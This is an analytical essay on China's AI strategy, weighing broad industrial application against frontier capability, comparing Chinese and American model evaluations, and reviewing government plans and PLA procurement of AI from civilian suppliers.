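Yu Xiaohui goes further than the others by arguing that wide use improves the models. Yu heads CAICT, and his article in *Qiushi* (2026), the Party's leading theoretical journal, carries more authority than a scholar's essay. He writes that China has every industrial category in the United Nations classification, and that each one needs AI suited to its work. Factories that install it produce high-quality data, which developers use to improve their models.

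If Yu is right, spending on applications also helps China catch up. This is plausible for specialized models, since a developer can hardly build good software for a blast furnace without furnace data. It is less clear that such data would help a general model reason or write code. Cai adds that Chinese industrial data follow inconsistent standards, lack expert labelling and are hard to transfer between institutions.

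### From 1 to 10

Huang calls original invention going "from 0 to 1" and scaling up going "from 1 to 10". He thinks China is weaker at invention and stronger at scaling up, and cites high-speed rail, 5G, mobile payments and electric vehicles as evidence.

He gives three reasons for this strength. China has a complete industrial chain, so a company in the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou can find every step from raw materials to sales within 100 kilometres. Its manufacturing is large enough to lower costs. Its companies, universities and government agencies have also learned to work together on new products, which he considers hard for other countries to copy.

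Huang attributes the weakness to culture. He follows Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua, who argues that Chinese tradition values learning for practical use and lacks the ideal of knowledge for its own sake. Sinification's introduction contrasts this with the view of the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who blamed the imperial examination system for holding back China's potential innovators. The difference matters for policy because a government can try to repair its institutions, but no amount of research funding might be enough to change a cultural habit.

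The cultural explanation is the weakest part of Huang's case, which doesn't depend much on it. His better evidence comes from two years of field research in the Greater Bay Area, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where scientists and company staff gave a much less optimistic account of Chinese technology than the public hears, especially in high-end chips, industrial software and precision instruments. He uses this evidence to criticize colleagues who think China could already run a technological system independent of the American one.

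Some people who build the models share his diagnosis. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that Chinese developers are experts at getting the most out of few chips, but lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Yu is more optimistic, writing that leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match or overtake rivals on key technologies soon after those technologies appear.

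Others doubt that China is ahead even at deployment. Hou (2026), in *Why China Is Falling Behind in AI*, belongs to a group that expects structural problems to keep Chinese companies behind. Paul Triolo, an American technology analyst, writes in his introduction to the article that this group worries most about a shift from "who has the best model" to "who builds the strongest ecosystem for deployment". Huang expects that part of the contest to suit China. Both could be right about different markets, because a company may be very good at making robots cheaply but struggle to sell business software.

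### How far behind is too far?

Huang measures the gap in technological generations. He thinks the United States was a full generation ahead until about 2023, and that the two countries now differ in performance within the same generation. He can accept that kind of lag, but he believes falling a generation behind would be dangerous because Washington wants to use its control of chips, models and the interfaces to them to make other countries follow its rules.

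His evidence for parity is mixed. He says that DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, matched the best closed models and cost much less to run. He also says that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip achieved about 90 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when running models. But he lists the A100 among the products of the previous stage, so Chinese chips seem to have remained a generation behind.

Yu writes that Chinese teams can often catch up on key technologies within one or two iteration cycles. A cycle is the time between one version of a top model and the next, and he says it now lasts weeks instead of months, which would make most lags very short. Caixin's digest puts the American lead in frontier language models at about seven months, or many cycles. The two claims are compatible only because Yu is referring to individual technologies, while the digest's figure is for whole models.

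None of these measures sets a limit on how large a lag is tolerable. According to Chow's *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*, Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors describe the gap in models as narrowing to "a manageable range". Without a threshold, people can call almost any gap manageable after the fact.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the gap matters. In it, a country's gain equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its firms that use them.

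| Illustrative case | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap, follower uses AI more widely | 100 × 20% = 20 | 90 × 40% = 36 |
| Leader's models become twice as capable | 200 × 20% = 40 | 90 × 40% = 36 |
| Leader's firms adopt AI as widely as the follower's | 100 × 40% = 40 | 90 × 40% = 36 |
| Leader far ahead, every firm in the follower country uses AI | 500 × 20% = 100 | 90 × 100% = 90 |

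When the gap in capability is small, the follower gains more because twice as many of its firms use AI. It keeps that advantage until the leader's models reach a capability of 180, double the follower's 90. At 200, the leader gains more even though no more of its firms use AI than before. Wide use can therefore make up for a small gap in capability but not a large one. Adoption also cannot exceed 100 percent of firms, while the calculation sets no limit on capability.

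A Chinese lead in applying AI may also be no more permanent than an American lead in models, because American firms can catch up in using AI. Cai says this is beginning to happen, as the United States makes up ground on data centres, power grids and applications in manufacturing.

Real economies differ from this calculation in ways that affect both sides. Some tasks require a minimum level of capability. If a model cannot design a working drug molecule, a thousand companies using it will not produce one, so a small gap in capability may determine whether the task can be done at all. For other tasks, such as reading labels on boxes, a better model adds almost nothing. The share of firms using AI is also a crude measure, because it counts a company that opened a chatbot account the same as one that rebuilt its production line. Cai warns that having many applications does not mean having good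 ones, and that making workable systems reliable remains an unsolved problem in industry, medicine and finance.

Even if the country gains more overall, many people may end up worse off. Di expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and he thinks Chinese applications will mainly displace science and engineering graduates. On his account, this displacement will come sooner the more the policy succeeds.

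How fast the leader can pull away depends partly on the "scaling law", the finding that models improve as developers use more computing power and data. Yu thinks the law still holds but with diminishing returns, which makes efficient engineering more valuable. The price of running mainstream models has fallen by 99 percent in three years, he writes, and cheaper models attract more users. If extra spending buys the leader less and less, a follower that spends less can stay close. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues, however, that American frontier models continued to improve substantially through scaling after DeepSeek's success. Both claims can be true, since diminishing returns can still be large enough to keep a richer competitor ahead.

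### Where the supporters disagree

Huang advises the government not to overinvest in basic research. He argues that foreign governments block China's access to technologies but not to scientific knowledge, which no one can block. He also complains that applied projects have obtained large sums under the label of basic research and then produced papers that industry cannot use. In his view, a country that aims only to avoid losing should spend on the technologies it needs most urgently.

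The argument works best while the leaders publish what they discover. But Di observes that American companies, including some that used to champion open source, have moved towards closed models. A follower can copy a published idea within weeks, but it may need much longer to rediscover an unpublished training method, and would need researchers good enough to do so.

Cai wants China to pursue frontier technology, basic research, industrial application and a global ecosystem at the same time. "Valuing application does not mean abandoning frontier innovation," she says, and she thinks the Chinese and American approaches are converging. She warns that American restrictions could make the gap permanent if China responds only with duplicate projects or inferior substitutes. But she does not rank her four goals, even though China is short of advanced chips and has to decide who gets them. She cites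 a Stanford estimate that American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, but notes that it excludes Chinese government money.

Yao agrees with Cai about research. He accepts that China excels at improving existing methods and concludes that it should put more resources into foundational research relative to deployment, the opposite of Huang's advice. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.AI, sees promise in younger researchers if the constant pressure to deliver products eases. His remark points to a tradeoff missing from Yu's account, since engineers who adapt a model for factories have less time to work on a new kind of model.

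CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a third view, from the Chinese AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu. He wants China to explore several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from little data. Staying just behind the Americans would make no sense to him because he thinks they may be taking the wrong route.

Huang and Cai also disagree about self-reliance. Huang opposes the pursuit of complete independence in technology and supply chains, which he blames on "technological nationalism". Buyers in many countries already reject products because they are labelled "Chinese AI", he writes, so China has more to lose than the United States from dividing technology by nationality. He recommends opening up even if the United States does not, through joint research, shared ownership and local operations abroad. Cai agrees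 that China needs foreign trust and partners, but she puts advanced chips first among its bottlenecks and wants it to strengthen chips and system software at home. Her position accounts for the risk that foreign suppliers will refuse to sell, which the openness Huang recommends cannot prevent.

Some authors want much more than parity. Di proposes to spread Chinese AI through developing countries first, as Mao Zedong's forces built strength in the countryside before taking the cities. Free open-source models would attract foreign developers and weaken American companies' hold on the market. Di would support the models with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure, and sell at a loss where necessary. Liu Shaoshan, in *China's AI Gambit*, compares open-source AI to the internet protocols that the United States spread in the late twentieth century, and presents the adoption of open-source AI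 abroad as a route to Chinese dominance. Li and his co-authors think Beijing could dismantle American dominance within 10 to 20 years.

Two countries can both avoid losing, so Huang's approach is easier to reconcile with stable relations than a pursuit of dominance. Outsiders may still struggle to tell the two strategies apart, because a cheap open model serves either one.

### What the government has asked for

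The State Council launched the AI+ programme in August 2025, a month before Huang's essay. It told officials to use China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and wide range of AI applications, which are close to the strengths Huang lists. According to Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese-language *Global Times*, the programme covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The government's 2026 work report called for extending it. *China's AI takes off* (2026), from the National University of Singapore, expects the AI+ guideline to steer China's domestic AI policy, but identifies shortages of advanced chips and growing overcapacity as constraints.

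General AI remains part of official policy. Caixin's digest says the new five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, seeks pathways to AGI. But Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told an American congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

Eight government bodies led by the industry ministry applied the programme to factories. They posted their plan on 7 January 2026, and CSET translated it as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The plan sets these targets for 2027:

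| What the plan counts | Target for 2027 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| Specialized models | Coverage of every industrial sector |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical applications to popularize | 500 |
| Companies chosen as benchmarks for others | 1,000 |
| Globally influential companies that lead an ecosystem | 2 to 3 |

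To keep up with the frontier, the plan supports training chips, AI servers, fast connections between chips, and laboratories for new approaches such as "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. To spread AI, it encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models, and state-owned enterprises to offer their operations for large-scale trials. That second measure closely matches Huang's advice that the state should create demand and let the market choose the technology.

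### Inside a steelworks

The plan's guidance for individual industries begins with steel. The ministries want a public dataset for the industry and models that cover every stage of production, from turning iron into molten steel to casting it into slabs and rolling the slabs into sheet. Developers are to combine the science of steelmaking with workers' practical experience, then build models for vision, prediction and decisions.

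For example, a camera might find small cracks in a finished sheet. A vision model would classify them, and other software would trace them to their cause, perhaps a slab that cooled too quickly. A prediction model would estimate which other slabs had the same fault. An agent could then adjust the cooling, take the suspect slabs out of the schedule and assign good ones to urgent orders. The plan lists these functions in general terms, along with constant monitoring of critical equipment. Its aims are better quality, safer work and less waste, but it gives no figures for defects, energy or the number of mills.

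Steelmaking supports the case for broad application because much of the work depends on local data and reliable sensors. A model that scores higher in mathematics may be no better at recognizing a crack, so a mill would lose little by using a model several months behind the frontier. The plan also promotes AI for writing software and discovering drugs, where a more capable model could help much more. The lag China can tolerate therefore depends on which industries benefit it most.

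The targets are a weak measure of broad application. A thousand benchmark companies are a tiny fraction of Chinese manufacturers, and none of the targets covers the share of firms that use AI, one of the two parts of the toy calculation. Officials could meet every target with well-funded showcases while most small factories carried on as before. The plan does encourage support for small and medium-sized companies, but its headline targets do not measure whether that support works.

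The ministries also differ from Huang in two ways. They want a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies by 2027, which is closer to self-reliance than to the openness he recommends, although they also invite foreign investment and support open source. They would steer companies away from "rat race" competition, in which too many firms crowd into the same business, whereas Huang would give local governments more freedom to experiment and back local firms, as Shenzhen did with the carmaker BYD. He admits this freedom can lead to corruption but thinks official inertia is the greater danger. Cai, like the ministries, worries about duplicated projects, and the risk is considerable when every province can offer vouchers to its own AI companies.

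## Can China hold the gap narrow, and does broad application pay?

Huang's case for "not losing" depends on Chinese developers staying close behind the Americans and on Chinese companies gaining enough from models that are several months old. The first condition is easier to check because several organizations test Chinese and American models side by side.

### From four months to nine

Epoch AI, an American research organization, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, and has also compared Chinese models directly with American ones. Its *Open-weight models* adds separate estimates for particular skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center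 for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields (CAISI 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in July 2026.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, is the most favourable to China, describing the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7 percent. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), a news analysis of 27 November, is the newest comparison and much less favourable. Ahmed warned that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

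| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average; 4 at least, 14 at most |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Top Chinese and top American models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months; 6 on a stricter rule |
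| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, level with American models such as Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI added tests that developers could not have seen, and on its full set the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test that involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The same two models can look almost equal or very far apart depending on the test,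 so a figure such as 2.7 percent is not very informative by itself.

CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model correctly. An independent analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, supports CAISI's results, concluding that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. But the LessWrong analysis also notes that outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger.

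American companies also keep some of their best models private, so comparisons of released models may understate their lead.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. The testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Cai Cuihong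 notes in the Guancha.cn interview that Moonshot admits in Kimi K3's technical report that the model is weaker overall than the best closed American models.

Analysts can use the same test scores and still get different estimates of the gap in months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Kimi was more than eight months behind when measured against GPT-5 and five months behind when measured against Gemini.

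The best single estimate of the gap for late 2026 is six or seven months. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers in AI safety, also puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A model that far behind can still be capable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

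### A steady lag can conceal a growing gap

Frontier models have gained about 15 points a year on Epoch's index since April 2024. The gap in points is the speed of progress multiplied by the lag:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in months ÷ 12

If progress is 15 points a year, a 4-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same lag is a gap of 10 points. The lag in months would not have changed, but users of the Chinese model would be twice as far behind in points.

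Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points in early 2026, more than the 5 points that a 4-month lag implies at 15 points a year. The difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for catching up, which counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to 6 months, or 7.5 points at the same rate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

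The record shows no clear trend in the lag. Epoch put the average for open models at three months between 2023 and October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. The British institute found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, when it was between six and ten months, but warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps American models made in April 2026. The best evidence that China can stay close is that it has done so for three years. But the lag in Epoch's comparison ranged from 4 to 14 months, so "close" has covered very different situations.

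### Rich labs and poor labs

On 10 January 2026, several leading Chinese AI researchers discussed their prospects at a summit organized by a Tsinghua laboratory. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* provides an English transcript. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.AI, said the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", despite the success of Chinese open-weight models. His company had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, so he had little to gain from playing down Chinese progress, which makes the remark more credible.

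The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20 percent and called that optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought it highly likely, provided that China solved its hardware problems, because Chinese teams catch up quickly once someone has proved that a method works. Their views are closer than they sound, because Lin was estimating the chance of taking the lead, and a country that never leads can still stay only six months behind for years. His pessimism therefore counts more against Di's hope that China will dominate than against Huang's hope that it will not lose.

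Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, while 80,000 Hours estimates roughly 16 times. Lin was more worried about how each side uses its chips, because Chinese companies need most of theirs to serve existing customers, whereas OpenAI and others can put huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this enlarges the difference. Suppose a Chinese company has 100 units of computing power and needs 90 to serve its customers, which leaves 10 for research. An American company with 1,600 units could use half for customers and still have 800 for research. The American company would have 16 times as much computing power in total but 80 times as much for research.

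Chinese developers have done well despite this because following takes less computing power than leading. According to Epoch's data, training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about one eleventh of the computing power that Epoch roughly estimates for GPT-5. Kimi scored 148.2 on the index, while GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier. Lin believes scarcity forces "poor" labs to improve their algorithms and infrastructure together, which richer labs have less reason to do. Tang wants developers to judge progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of resources.

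Part of the saving may depend on the leader, however. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which avoids some of the cost of discovering how to produce them. Ahmed lists export controls and an American crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, above all American chips. If that is right, Washington has some influence over whether Huang's strategy remains possible.

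### What Huawei's clusters can make up for

To make up for weaker chips, Huawei connects a great many of them so that they work as one machine. Hypothetically, if a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one, three can in principle replace one American chip. The Chinese machine will need more electricity and cabling, but China is well placed to supply the electricity, and Yao counts power and infrastructure among the country's advantages.

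Clusters handle chatbot questions more easily than they train large models. An operator can divide questions from thousands of users among separate groups of chips. During training, the chips must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection or a broken part can hold up the rest. Good networking and software reduce these delays, but Chinese engineers have to develop much of that software for Huawei's chips themselves.

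Arranging chips differently does not increase the number that China can make. At the same invented ratio, 300,000 Chinese chips do the work of at most 100,000 American ones, whether they are in one building or thirty. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai says the bottleneck runs through the whole supply chain, from chip design and advanced manufacturing to packaging and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A large cluster needs more chips, packaging and memory, so it uses up the scarce supply faster.

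Designing better chips also takes time and foresight. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what AI models would look like in three years, because a new chip takes about that long to develop. He did not dare to commit to a prediction, and the company missed its chance. The basic design of large models ended up changing little.

Cai expects American pressure to raise costs first and then to increase the use of domestic substitutes. She thinks it may lead to a real jump in capability, but only after a long process and not automatically.

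### What the customers report

Whether broad application pays is much harder to test. The best evidence would be before-and-after figures from ordinary factories, such as defects per tonne of steel, output per worker, or the share of AI projects still running after a year. The government's manufacturing plan instead counts models, datasets and benchmark companies. Caixin Global's AI-generated digest of the Stanford report mentions productivity gains of 14 to 50 percent from AI, but not for Chinese factories in particular. The digest also puts China ahead in robots, but gives robots a success rate of only 12 percent on real-world tasks.

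In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a critique of American anxiety about China, Qian complains that people mistake ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole landscape. The criticism also applies to Chinese enthusiasts, whose evidence includes a single example, Di's robot café, and an ambition, the target of 1,000 industrial agents.

People who sell AI to Chinese companies are often less enthusiastic than the ministries. At the January summit, Yang Qiang, a veteran computer scientist, said business use lagged because companies were conservative and unwilling to pay. Yao called the American business market more mature. Lin said American suppliers had told him of huge demand from programmers, and that China had seen nothing on that scale. These remarks predate most of the models in the table, and demand may have grown since. But they describe paying customers,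 whom the official targets do not cover.

Lin also said that much of the data business customers supply was "pure junk", which made adapting models to their needs a headache. This counts against Yu Xiaohui's argument that factories will produce high-quality data and so improve the models. Lin added that newer training methods need far less cleaning and labelling, so poor data may become less of an obstacle. If so, China would also gain less from its wealth of industrial data.

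Chinese chatbots have many consumer users but are not ahead of their American competitors. 80,000 Hours puts ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT at more than twice that many a week. ChatGPT has users in many countries, so these figures don't show that Americans use AI more than Chinese people do.

Price is an advantage for Chinese models, though not always a large one. At advertised prices, one long run of the British institute's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A Chinese factory therefore saves a lot by using a Chinese model instead of a top American one, but much less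 if a small American model would be good enough.

### When second best is good enough

Yao gave the summit an example of why customers might refuse a slightly weaker model. A well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five. If each mistake takes an hour to find and fix, the engineer spends five hours a day on corrections with the weaker model and one with the best. Yao concludes that businesses will pay extra for the best model and that the gap between it and the rest will widen. At least in programming and similar work, this is a serious problem for Huang's fourth premise, that a small lag is tolerable.

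For consumers, Yao thinks the model matters less. Someone who asks what to eat today gets a better answer if the system knows the weather, the neighbourhood and what the person's spouse likes. A stronger model would add little. Yao also said that better deployment in companies can raise returns tenfold or even a hundredfold without improving the model. He gave no data for either figure, but his point about deployment is the best argument for broad application that any of the company researchers made.

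The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. The best model may well be worth its price where a single mistake is expensive or hard to notice, but an older one is often good enough for a steelworks.

### Cai's three constraints

In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai divides China's difficulties into three areas. The first is core technology and its inputs, including skilled people, chips and data. China needs more experts in chip architecture and basic algorithms, and more who understand both AI and a field such as biology or materials. Training them takes many years.

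Her second constraint is the difficulty of turning applications into an industry. In Cai's view, a system that works in one factory must also be reliable, raise productivity year after year and work in other factories without engineers rebuilding it each time. This standard is demanding, but it is a better measure than the number of applications. She adds that China must use its computing power more efficiently, to avoid duplicated construction and a mismatch between supply and demand.

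Such waste is possible even when chips are scarce. If ten cities each build a modest computing centre, the country may own many chips but have no cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Some centres could be half idle while the leading developers wait for capacity. The National University of Singapore's study of AI+ and the ministries behind the manufacturing plan raise similar concerns, and CAICT has warned of a bubble in robotics. These concerns don't prove that most of the spending is wasted. Electric vehicles, which Huang cites as a success, also drew many companies into the same business, and their competition lowered prices.

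Cai's third constraint is that success outside China takes more than releasing a good model. Developers must also build products on it, and foreign customers must trust it with their data. She suggests different degrees of openness for different technologies, with better licences and patents. Companies that give their models away also struggle to earn much from them. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less to spend on chips.

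### When AI speeds up AI research

The arguments so far depend on a lead staying roughly the same size unless somebody works to change it. But many researchers at American frontier companies expect AI to take over more and more of the work of building AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian explains that many in Washington and San Francisco conclude from this that whoever starts the process first wins, a view on which China's factories hardly matter.

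If AI speeds up research in both countries, China can fall further behind in points while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose that both countries gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index and China is six months behind, a gap of 7.5 points. In January the best American model becomes good enough to double the speed of American research. By July the Americans have gained 15 points, while Chinese developers have only reached the American level of January, so the gap is now 15 points. If Chinese models then double the speed of Chinese research too, both countries gain 30 points a year from July onwards. The gap stays at 15 points, which at that speed is still six months of progress.

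So self-improvement can double the gap in ability without changing the lag in months. The lag grows only if the follower cannot repeat the leader's acceleration. If Chinese research speeds up by half instead of doubling, China gains 22.5 points a year while the leader gains 30, and the gap widens by 7.5 points every year.

The shortage of computing power makes this second case quite plausible. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, so Lin's complaint would apply even more strongly. American companies could also keep their best models for internal use, so Chinese developers couldn't distill or imitate them. Huang's strategy is in most danger if both happen together.

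There are also reasons to expect slower change. At the summit, Yao described self-improvement as a gradual evolution that had already begun, with AI writing much of the code for its own products. Lin suggested that training AI may become a standard procedure, which would make it easier to copy. Qian notes that some people expect the messier work of managing projects and organizations to take longer to automate. However, Yao named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead if a new paradigm appeared by 2027, which fits the usual pattern of Chinese teams following a proven method.

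### The plan's wording on AGI

The objection would be most damaging to a country that cared only about application. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian quotes. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian argues that it must mean AGI here, because the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models". The argument is good but not conclusive, since general-purpose AI could be a field and large models one product within it.

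The plan gives AGI limited weight. It uses the verb "explore" for AGI, its summary does not mention AGI, and its sentence on large models calls for using them in valuable applications. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but unconvinced. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. He thinks that for AGI a machine must be able to cope with physical surroundings and with people, as well as process data.

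Chinese companies are more explicit. Z.AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek have all named AGI as a goal or described how they hope to reach it. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, wants to build a "brain", give it hands and feet, and let it learn from the results of its actions. Wu Yongming, who heads Alibaba, argues that AI cannot keep improving itself on a fixed stock of human writing and needs contact with the physical world, which robots and factories would supply. For people who think this way, broad application is part of the route to AGI, so there is little need to choose between the two.

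This theory also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian suspects that the shortage of computing power encourages researchers to favour paths that depend less on it, though she thinks many of them sincerely believe in those paths. American companies have plenty of chips and expect software to be decisive, a theory that suits them just as well. Neither theory has passed a real test yet.

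Some Chinese developers are automating their own work without calling it a path to AGI. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Both figures come from the developers themselves, and neither measures how much faster research became. People can still make the important decisions when AI writes most of a company's code, and 100 new designs matter little if none outperforms the existing ones.

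Some prominent people still argue that China should put application first. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategies, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China uses AI for practical development problems while Americans pursue questions about human and superhuman existence. But according to Qian, state-backed laboratories have learned to present AGI research as a contribution to AI+, so the government's figures for "application" may include some of the work that Gong and Ren consider secondary.

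## Does applying AI across industry also build military power?

Huang Ping and Yu Xiaohui defend broad application mainly in terms of costs, customers and productivity, but Xi has linked industrial technology to the armed forces. At China's yearly legislative meetings in March 2024, he called for "new quality productive forces" and "new quality combat forces" to merge efficiently and reinforce each other, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*. The first phrase is the Party's term for industries built on advanced technology, and the second is its military counterpart. A *People's Daily* article said that fighting power now depends less on how weapons compare than on how whole systems fare against each other, which would make a country's factories part of its military strength.

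The "AI + Manufacturing" plan from MIIT, the industry ministry, is also meant to create new quality productive forces, but its general requirements cover industry and do not mention the armed forces. They call for the "intelligentization" (智能化) of industry, which is also the PLA's word for its own goal. This is weak evidence of a military link, because the word is an ordinary term for making something intelligent. Xi's statement is much stronger evidence, since he commands the armed forces and made the connection explicitly.

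RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that Chinese leaders want AI for both economic development and military capability, although discussion in Beijing focuses on industry. The leadership therefore has a military purpose in applying AI broadly, but none of this shows that this purpose was the main reason for AI+.

### Military-civil fusion

The policy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces is called military-civil fusion (军民融合). It grew out of a policy with nearly the opposite aim, under which Deng Xiaoping in 1978 encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to become more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. Civilian companies and universities are now supposed to supply the PLA and compete with the state arms makers for contracts.

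Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but the policy continues. Tang finds it in the plan for 2026 to 2030, along with "spin-on" mechanisms for bringing civilian technology into the PLA (*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*). Tang takes the repetition of old policies as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect. That is plausible, but governments also repeat policies that work, so the PLA's contracts are a better test of whether the reforms had much effect.

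### Who wins the contracts?

The CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, and defines a "nontraditional vendor" as a company that declares no state ownership.

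| Type of supplier | Number among the 338 | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, so the PLA is buying AI from newer companies. But these vendors received only about 26 percent of the disclosed money, because the PLA still relies on its traditional suppliers, the state companies, for the larger contracts.

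"Nontraditional" companies also don't always have civilian backgrounds. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapon system. Tengden's founder had been a senior engineer at the AVIC institute in Chengdu where Zhang Xianzhe works, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company.

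Universities with no formal place in the defence sector sell to the PLA too. Tsinghua, whose CISS runs the dialogue with Brookings, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15. Its tasks included designing underwater drones quickly and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, according to Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

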